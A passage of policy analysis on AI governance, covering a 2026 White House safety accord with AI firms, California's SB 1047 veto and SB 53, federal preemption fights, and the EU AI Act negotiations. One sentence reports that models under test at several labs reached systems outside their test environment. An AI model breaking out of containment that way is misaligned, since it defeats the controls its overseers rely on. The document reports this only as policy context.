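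All this makes Conner's description plausible but does not establish it. In a true licensing system, the government would punish or block companies for skipping the review. The Anthropic case is different because the government acted against a particular model that it considered dangerous. The claim is hard to check because the framework is secret. If the rules give companies a free choice, the White House could easily prove it by publishing them.

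### The accord of 29 September 2026

By the autumn, some AI companies were asking for more regulation than Trump wanted to give them. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework on the day Trump signed Order 14409. The blueprint proposed turning recent and pending state laws into national rules, and it appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, industry leaders' warnings about AI grew more urgent, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

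Trump instead invited the companies to the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists those who signed the accord with him: the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

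The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
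- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A committee of independent directors** that receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

The clause about break-ins was a response to recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models under test had reached systems outside the test environment. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

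Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not binding in any other way. It has no penalties and no regulator, and each company finds its own auditor. The last layer relies on directors, and OpenAI's directors could not even permanently remove their chief executive in 2023. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but set no date.

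The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slower frontier development among them, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks, whom Basu describes as a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

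Trump had the stronger position in that negotiation. Without an accord, he would have kept a policy he was happy with, while the companies that wanted federal rules would have gained nothing. Nor was any one company's signature essential. If Amodei had refused, Trump could have signed with the other five and blamed Anthropic for not joining. If several of the largest developers had refused together and insisted on legislation, Trump would have found it much harder to present self-regulation as what the industry wanted.

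On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that it sets the preferred term for official documents and communications. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The order changes the government's terminology but not developers' duties. A later president could reverse it with another order, which may be why Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

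Johnson stood beside Trump at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, had found industry leaders already bracing for a Democratic victory in the November midterms. The Democrats won, and from January 2027 they will have more control over which bills get a vote, though they will need two-thirds support in both chambers to override a Trump veto.

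## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and what it delayed

States can also write rules for AI developers, and most of the leading American developers are in California. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator.

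Newsom had power over SB 1047 because his decision came last. A governor can stop a bill after the legislature has passed it, even after staying out of all the earlier bargaining. In California, this requires a veto, because a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and more than 10^26 computing operations, the same operations threshold as in Biden's order. It also covered some retrained versions of those models if the retraining cost more than $10 million.

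Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training and testing.

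Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. This last category is the closest to takeover scenarios.

The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have an outside firm audit them every year. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute,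 and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Wiener had softened the bill on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors:

- The bill no longer created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. An existing state agency took over its main tasks under a nine-member board.
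- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to stop sooner.
- Executives no longer risked a perjury charge over their safety statements. The start-up investor Y Combinator had told developers they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains.

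A few amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and, according to the bill's record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), moved the first compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, thought the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original.

### The votes and the missing override

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the new version 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. The softened bill met more opposition in the Senate than the stricter one had, probably because the campaign against it had grown so much over the summer.

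Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047's supporters had three votes to spare in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. (Astral Codex Ten gives counts of 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, which would leave them five short in the Assembly.) Sixteen Assembly seats had no recorded vote, so the missing votes could in principle have come from there.

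Nobody tried to override the veto. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* called an override a major hurdle and an unusual step, and California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. The legislature had also finished its regular business a month earlier. Its leaders would have had to bring members back during an election campaign to defeat a governor of their own party, with no sign that they could get the votes they lacked. CalMatters still lists consideration of the veto as "pending".

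If legislators' positions are held fixed, Newsom's decision determined the outcome, since SB 1047 would have become law if he had signed it or taken no action. The size of the legislative majorities may overstate support for the bill, because a legislator who expects a veto can vote for a bill to please its supporters without having to live under the resulting law.

### Who pressed the governor

OpenAI argued mainly about who should regulate. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal agencies were better placed to manage risks such as biological weapons, and warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It cited Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later, as evidence that the federal government was already acting.

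Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported, and Meta held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill. The two companies spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum also covered dozens of other policies, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*.

Some opponents had closer connections to Newsom. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a critical opinion piece in Transformer. The piece also cites reports that Ron Conway, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, lobbied hard against the bill. Conway had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a 2021 recall attempt.

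Fellow Democrats may have mattered at least as much as donors. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and ignored demonstrable harms such as deepfakes (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also publicly opposed it. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, praised Wiener's amendments but still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's core. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but thought the state should defer to Washington on AI.

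According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, the letter's first three signatories had taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the money changed their minds. Lofgren represents San José, in Silicon Valley, and would have had reasons to listen to the industry even without donations.

SB 1047's supporters also included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic's support was more cautious. Its chief executive wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this", and listed its remaining objections (Anthropic, 2024). Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a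 poll with neutral wording agreed on by supporters and opponents.

Opponents could threaten to move jobs and investment out of California, while supporters had no such threat to make. The threat was weaker than it sounded because the bill would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever their offices were, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out. It could still sway Newsom if he believed the companies would leave.

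### Three explanations for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Few people on either side believed the part of Newsom's veto message about small models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill with a lower threshold. Newsom had not asked for a lower threshold, either. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature.

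Newsom's objection to SB 1047's focus on large models can hardly have been decisive in itself, because he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind, or found the threshold acceptable in a law that mostly requires companies to publish information.

Newsom also objected that the bill could hinder innovation. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported. His veto message mentions the risk of "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. This concern is more believable than the one about small models because he raised it before he had a decision to defend.

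The second explanation is lobbying. Newsom told the *Los Angeles Times* that the fate of a bill like this can depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was. Politicians don't usually admit to being so easily swayed, so the remark deserves some weight. It is still weak evidence, because no public record identifies the last caller and both sides were calling. Google, OpenAI, Pelosi and Marc Andreessen thanked him after the veto, but that doesn't show that any of them persuaded him.

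Newsom may not have needed much persuading to veto the bill. His political career began in San Francisco during the technology boom, Google's founders attended his wedding, and he entered government partly because he was annoyed at having to install a mop sink in his wine shop. By Dahl's measure, lobbyists had power only to the extent that they changed the outcome, and a governor with these instincts might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying. But that same year he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of technology trade groups, so industry opposition was not enough to stop every bill.

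With SB 1047, unlike the children's law, Newsom had little way of knowing who was right about the bill's effects, and senior Democrats were telling him not to sign. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento who couldn't predict those effects might have found a veto safer. Opposition from Pelosi and the House members made a veto look less like a favour to Meta.

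The third explanation, presidential ambition, is the weakest. Newsom could not run in 2024 because Kamala Harris was already the nominee, though he might have been thinking about later elections. But ambition doesn't explain much about the veto, because it could have pushed him either way. A veto pleased rich donors, but signing would have pleased actors, unions and most voters in the poll.

Most plausibly, Newsom already feared for California's lead in AI, lobbying strengthened that fear, and opposition to the bill from prominent Democrats meant a veto carried little political risk. The evidence does not show that any single lobbyist, donor or member of Congress was pivotal.

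### What came back in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with several experts on AI policy, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a prominent critic of SB 1047. This effort became a working group on frontier models. Wiener introduced his new bill, SB 53, in February 2025 and promised to watch the group's work closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The group's final report in June recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match these recommendations.

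This time the governor's office helped refine the bill before it reached his desk, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports. The veto had therefore also given Newsom influence over the second bill's content. He chose the experts whose report shaped it, and Wiener had a strong reason to write something he would sign.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must post a report before offering a new frontier model to others and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", defined in the California Legislature's *SB 53* as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk.

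| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write and publish one | Large developers write and publish one | Delayed a year |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Lost |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off every copy they control | No such duty | Lost |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None required | Lost |
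| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Delayed, and usually slower |
| Cloud companies | Identify customers who could train a covered model | No such duty | Lost |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Lower, but easier to impose |
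| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report serious risks | Similar, for fewer staff | Delayed a year |
| Updating the rules | A state agency can change the compute threshold | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature | Weaker |
| Public computing cluster | A group plans one | A group plans one | Delayed a year |

Most of SB 1047's duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, and SB 53's began on 1 January 2026. The gap is smaller than a year for SB 1047's largest penalties, because the attorney general could not have sought them for anything that happened before 2026.

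The lost provisions matter more. SB 1047 would have given the state grounds to stop a release, while SB 53 mainly lets officials and the public find out what a developer plans and whether it has followed through. A company that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it has little to fear from SB 53. Anthropic warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices".

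SB 53 does require disclosure of one kind of secret that matters a great deal in *AI 2027*. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenBrain would have been legally required to tell California something about Agent-4. But officials would have depended on OpenBrain's own assessment, and SB 53 would not have let them order the company to stop.

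It is also uncertain how much SB 1047 would have achieved in practice. Developers would have judged for themselves, at least at first, whether a risk was "unreasonable", and they would probably have challenged the law in court. The clearest loss is the audits, which would have given outsiders a regular look at companies' safety work. In September 2026 the companies that signed Trump's accord voluntarily promised outside audits, nine months after SB 1047 would have begun to require them.

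### The fight over federal override

Developers can also ask Congress to override state laws, so that they would not have to win over each governor. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The vote was so lopsided that no single senator was pivotal. The outcome was settled the day before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas that would have shortened the ban to five years. After that, supporters of the ban had little to gain from voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The law firm Skadden, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), noted both the ban's failure in Congress and the contrast between SB 53 and the Trump administration's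 lighter approach.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

Trump's order evidently didn't deter New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the state's RAISE Act about a week later. The legislature had passed the bill in June, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York as still weighing its own law when Newsom signed his. But like Newsom, Hochul used her veto power to get a weaker law. She signed only after legislators agreed to bring the act closer to SB 53, which meant dropping a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's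 legislature had approved such a ban in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

The industry also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Influencing elections is slower and costs more than lobbying a governor, but an act of Congress could override every state's AI laws at once.

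By October 2026 even Anthropic, which had supported state laws, wanted Congress to limit them. That month Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Washington, which would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web. In its letter to Newsom two years earlier, the company had supported action by California partly because it doubted that Congress would act in time. If an equally strong federal law replaced SB 53, the public would lose little and developers would avoid a different set of rules in each state. A weaker one would free developers from some of the duties that had survived Newsom's veto.

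## How a few member states changed the EU AI Act

No single government can stop an ordinary European Union law the way Governor Newsom could stop SB 1047, but several together can form a blocking minority, a group large enough to defeat a law that most of the others want. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were one country short of a blocking minority against binding rules for foundation models, which the final AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. They brought the negotiations close to collapse and won some concessions, but the final Act kept binding rules.

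### How three institutions agree on a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, must then approve the same text. Negotiators from all three institutions work out that text in closed talks called trilogues. The country that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the governments. Spain held the presidency in late 2023, and Belgium took over in January 2024.

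Parliament and the Council can each block a law. Most laws need a qualified majority in the Council, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines as at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states representing more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the population shares for 2023:

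Germany 18.59% + France 15.16% + Italy 13.32% = 47.07%

The three states have well over 35% of the EU's population between them, but blocking the Act required at least four states. If the other 24 had all voted for it, it would have passed even though they represented just 53% of the population. Any fourth state would have completed the block, so Malta, with 0.12% of the population, would have been as useful as Spain, with 10.6%. In the same way, the shareholder with one vote in the earlier example had as much power as the one with 49.

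The three governments' opposition mattered even without a fourth state. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) assumed on 21 November that the Council would have no qualified majority for rules the three rejected. That was correct only if another state joined them, but Spain could hardly be sure that none would. The Council also prefers consensus, and outvoting its three largest members would have been extraordinary.

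### From the tiered plan to the deal

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models. France helped introduce them in May 2022, when it held the presidency and proposed regulating these models regardless of how people used them, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. ChatGPT came out that November, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model.

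*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that negotiators were close to agreeing on two tiers of rules by the trilogue of 24 October. All foundation models would have light duties, and the most powerful, most of which came from outside Europe, would have stricter ones. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November.

At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked for the plan to be withdrawn. Parliament's team walked out because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%", but that by the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50%.

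The three governments set out their alternative on 18 November in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate those. Developers of foundation models would have to publish a "model card" with information such as a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, and would otherwise follow codes of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could consider adding them if developers repeatedly broke the codes. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

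The Commission offered a compromise a day later that kept a separate tier for the most powerful models but, according to TIME, added only a non-binding code for them. On 27 November, Parliament's negotiators said they could accept codes if the most powerful models also faced binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Spain refused to go beyond codes.

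The final trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours, the negotiators had provisional terms for the models but were stuck on police use of AI, so they broke off to sleep. They finished on 8 December, after about 37 hours of talks. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced a "binding but balanced framework" for large models in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

### What each side got

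| | Spain's draft, 5 November | The three governments, 18 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance | Model cards | Transparency duties, including a summary of training content |
| The most powerful models | Public registration, risk assessments and audits | No separate tier | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident monitoring |
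| How to identify them | The Commission sets criteria within 18 months | No need to | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, without sanctions at first | Binding, with penalties; following a code is one way to comply |

The three governments' clearest objections were to a two-tier system and legally binding duties, but the Act includes both. Parliament also got much more of what it wanted than seemed likely from the Commission's compromise.

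The governments did get a larger role for codes, and the final Act replaced the auditing duties in Spain's draft with a requirement that developers evaluate their own models. The threshold probably mattered more to them. It let the French developer Mistral AI calculate for itself whether it would fall in the upper tier, which it could not have known for up to 18 months under Spain's draft. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying, wrote in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold.

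The relief was likely to be temporary, because the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is only a tenth of the one in Biden's order. The Act lets the Commission update the threshold, and France cared a good deal about how the Commission would use that power.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the three governments' campaign "largely successful" because most of the duties Parliament wanted in June were gone by December. But Parliament had already given up equal rules for all models by 24 October, more than two weeks before the walkout. The walkout and the joint paper came too late to have caused that concession, though earlier pressure from governments may have.

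### Parliament's leverage and the election deadline

Parliament could refuse to pass the Act, but how much leverage this gave it depended on how much each side would mind having no law. Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and the formal steps take months, so negotiators needed a deal by about February. IAPP (2023) expected that missing that deadline would delay the law by at least another year, with talks restarting under a Hungarian presidency, new commissioners and perhaps a very different Parliament.

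If foundation models had been the only issue, the three governments could have accepted having no law. Their companies would have had no duties, which was close to what the governments were asking for. But they would also have lost the rest of the Act, which they said they supported, and would have taken much of the blame. Spain wanted an agreement before its presidency ended on 31 December, and Breton wanted the EU to be the first to regulate AI.

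Parliament's negotiators were also under pressure and didn't hide it. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said publicly that "we feel the urge to come to an agreement", which risked weakening Parliament's bargaining position. His colleague Dragoș Tudorache called 6 December "the last date".

Everyone was in a hurry, so Parliament's unity probably decided the outcome. According to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, Parliament was united in wanting binding rules for the most powerful models. The Council was divided over them, and its own presidency had drafted such rules a month earlier.

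Parliament may also have made concessions on other issues in exchange for the model rules. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* reports that it accepted an exemption for military AI and allowed police to use biometric identification to prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes. Tudorache had described the disputes over models, policing and governance as "interlinked", so a trade is plausible, but the talks were secret and nobody has documented one.

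### How France ran out of allies

The governments still had to approve the December deal, and France, Germany and Italy were unhappy with it. President Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than other countries did. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, complained that the rules for large models would hurt newcomers. Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023) pointed out that the three countries would need a fourth to block the deal.

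Belgium presented the final text on 24 January 2024 and, by Bertuzzi's account, gave the governments a take-it-or-leave-it choice. This made Belgium an agenda setter in Tsebelis's sense. France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opponents to win changes or even reject the deal. The French economy minister's office asked for new talks with Parliament, but Belgium feared there was no time for them.

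Austria and Slovakia also had reservations, so a block was arithmetically possible. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gives the shares for 2024:

- Germany, France, Austria and Slovakia had 37.06% of the population, enough to block the Act even without Italy.
- France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia had 31.59%. They would have needed another country about the size of the Netherlands.

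The outcome therefore depended on Germany, where opposition came mainly from Wissing's party, the liberal FDP. His coalition partners disagreed with him, and on 30 January he dropped his opposition. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* reported that, according to a spokesman, Wissing had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. If the coalition had stayed deadlocked and Germany had abstained, the abstention would have helped France as much as a vote against the Act.

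Germany's decision ended the threat of a block, but it may not have changed the result. Austria complained that the Act gave the police too much freedom, which had little to do with sparing Mistral, and it might never have voted with France. The French government was also divided. Its culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders, and its interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it chose to avoid a dispute.

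All 27 governments approved the text on 2 February. By then, voting against it would only have isolated France. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had secured regular updates to the compute threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble. Its economy ministry said "we have been heard". But governments, like lobbyists, have a motive to describe a defeat as a success, and one of Agence Europe's sources said the text had hardly changed in the final weeks.

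### Whether Mistral and Aleph Alpha tipped the balance

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that two start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" by winning over their governments. Both had access to those governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. Mistral had only 22 employees, but Macron's former digital minister, Cédric O, was one of its owners and advisers.

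O had said in 2022, while still in government, that "we need more regulation". In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's draft, and that October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest.

The companies' main argument, that the EU should regulate applications and not models, also appeared in the governments' paper. Aleph Alpha made this argument in its lobbying documents, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made it in public. Another French founder, Stanislas Polu of Dust, boasted after a dinner with Macron that he could say something one week and see the state announce a policy based on it the next. The quoted remark doesn't mention the AI Act, so it isn't direct evidence that founders influenced France's position on it.

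The order of events fits this explanation. France wanted rules for these models in May 2022, Mistral was founded in April 2023, and France opposed such rules in November 2023. But so much else happened in those 18 months, including the release of ChatGPT, that the timing fits other explanations nearly as well.

American lobbying may also have played a part. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes a 2021 estimate that technology companies, mostly American, were spending more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. American developers also had the most to gain from abolishing the upper tier, since they made most of the models it would cover.

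Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act noticed American lobbying fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been a front. The deal was announced after the vote, so it is weak evidence of this at most. The final threshold is evidence against American control of the outcome, because it covered OpenAI's model but not Mistral's.

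The other rival explanation is that the governments already wanted national AI champions. Macron announced €500 million to support them in June 2023, and in August Germany promised to nearly double its AI research funding, to almost €1 billion over two years. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said Europe would gain little from having the best regulation but no companies. In April, an internal memo had recommended making his ministry more visible in AI because of the heavy media coverage. Italy also objected, which suggests that a government could do so without a start-up lobbying it.

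Industrial policy probably explains why the governments were receptive, and the start-ups gave them an argument and a company to cite as an example. Without Mistral, France might still have wanted lighter rules, but it seems less likely to have risked the whole Act for them at the last moment. American lobbying seems the weakest of the three explanations for the November revolt, though it may have had more influence in the months before.

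The final text imposed the binding duties that the start-ups had opposed, so they were not decisive in shaping it. Mensch later called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised improvements "on the finish line". They may have been sincere, given where the threshold ended up, but they also had investors and customers to reassure.

### The delays of 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024, with different duties starting on different dates. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to change some of these through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package that also loosened data and privacy rules. The package is supposed to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

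The biggest change delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. According to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, the rules for stand-alone systems were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The association gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products, which already had an extra year under the original Act.

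The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, because the omnibus did not postpone it. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted the EU to regulate applications rather than models, yet three years later the model rules were in force and the main rules for applications were on hold.

The official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines to work out how to comply, and these weren't ready (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). It could also be true that the EU simply gave itself more time, as the legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, thought the talk of competitiveness was mostly cosmetic.

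The Commission is arguably most responsible for the delay because it wrote the proposal, but Parliament and the Council both had to agree. No small group of governments could have imposed the delay on the others, though some may have encouraged the Commission to propose it.

Missing the deadline would also have had a different effect than in 2023, when failure to agree would have left the EU without an AI Act. In 2026, the high-risk rules would have taken effect on 2 August whether or not the standards existed, so the side that wanted a delay needed a deal more. A first attempt collapsed in April, but negotiators settled in May, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Supporters of the original timetable were in a good position to ask for a concession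 like this, but it is unclear whether they demanded it in return for the delay or both sides wanted it anyway.

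## Which AI companies signed or refused the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed outside experts to write the Code and then asked developers to sign it. Because the Commission needed their consent, developers could ask for something in return. They had this leverage for most of a year and probably used it to get a weaker Code. Most of the big developers then signed, but Meta refused.

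### A voluntary Code for compulsory duties

The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits it to 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks.

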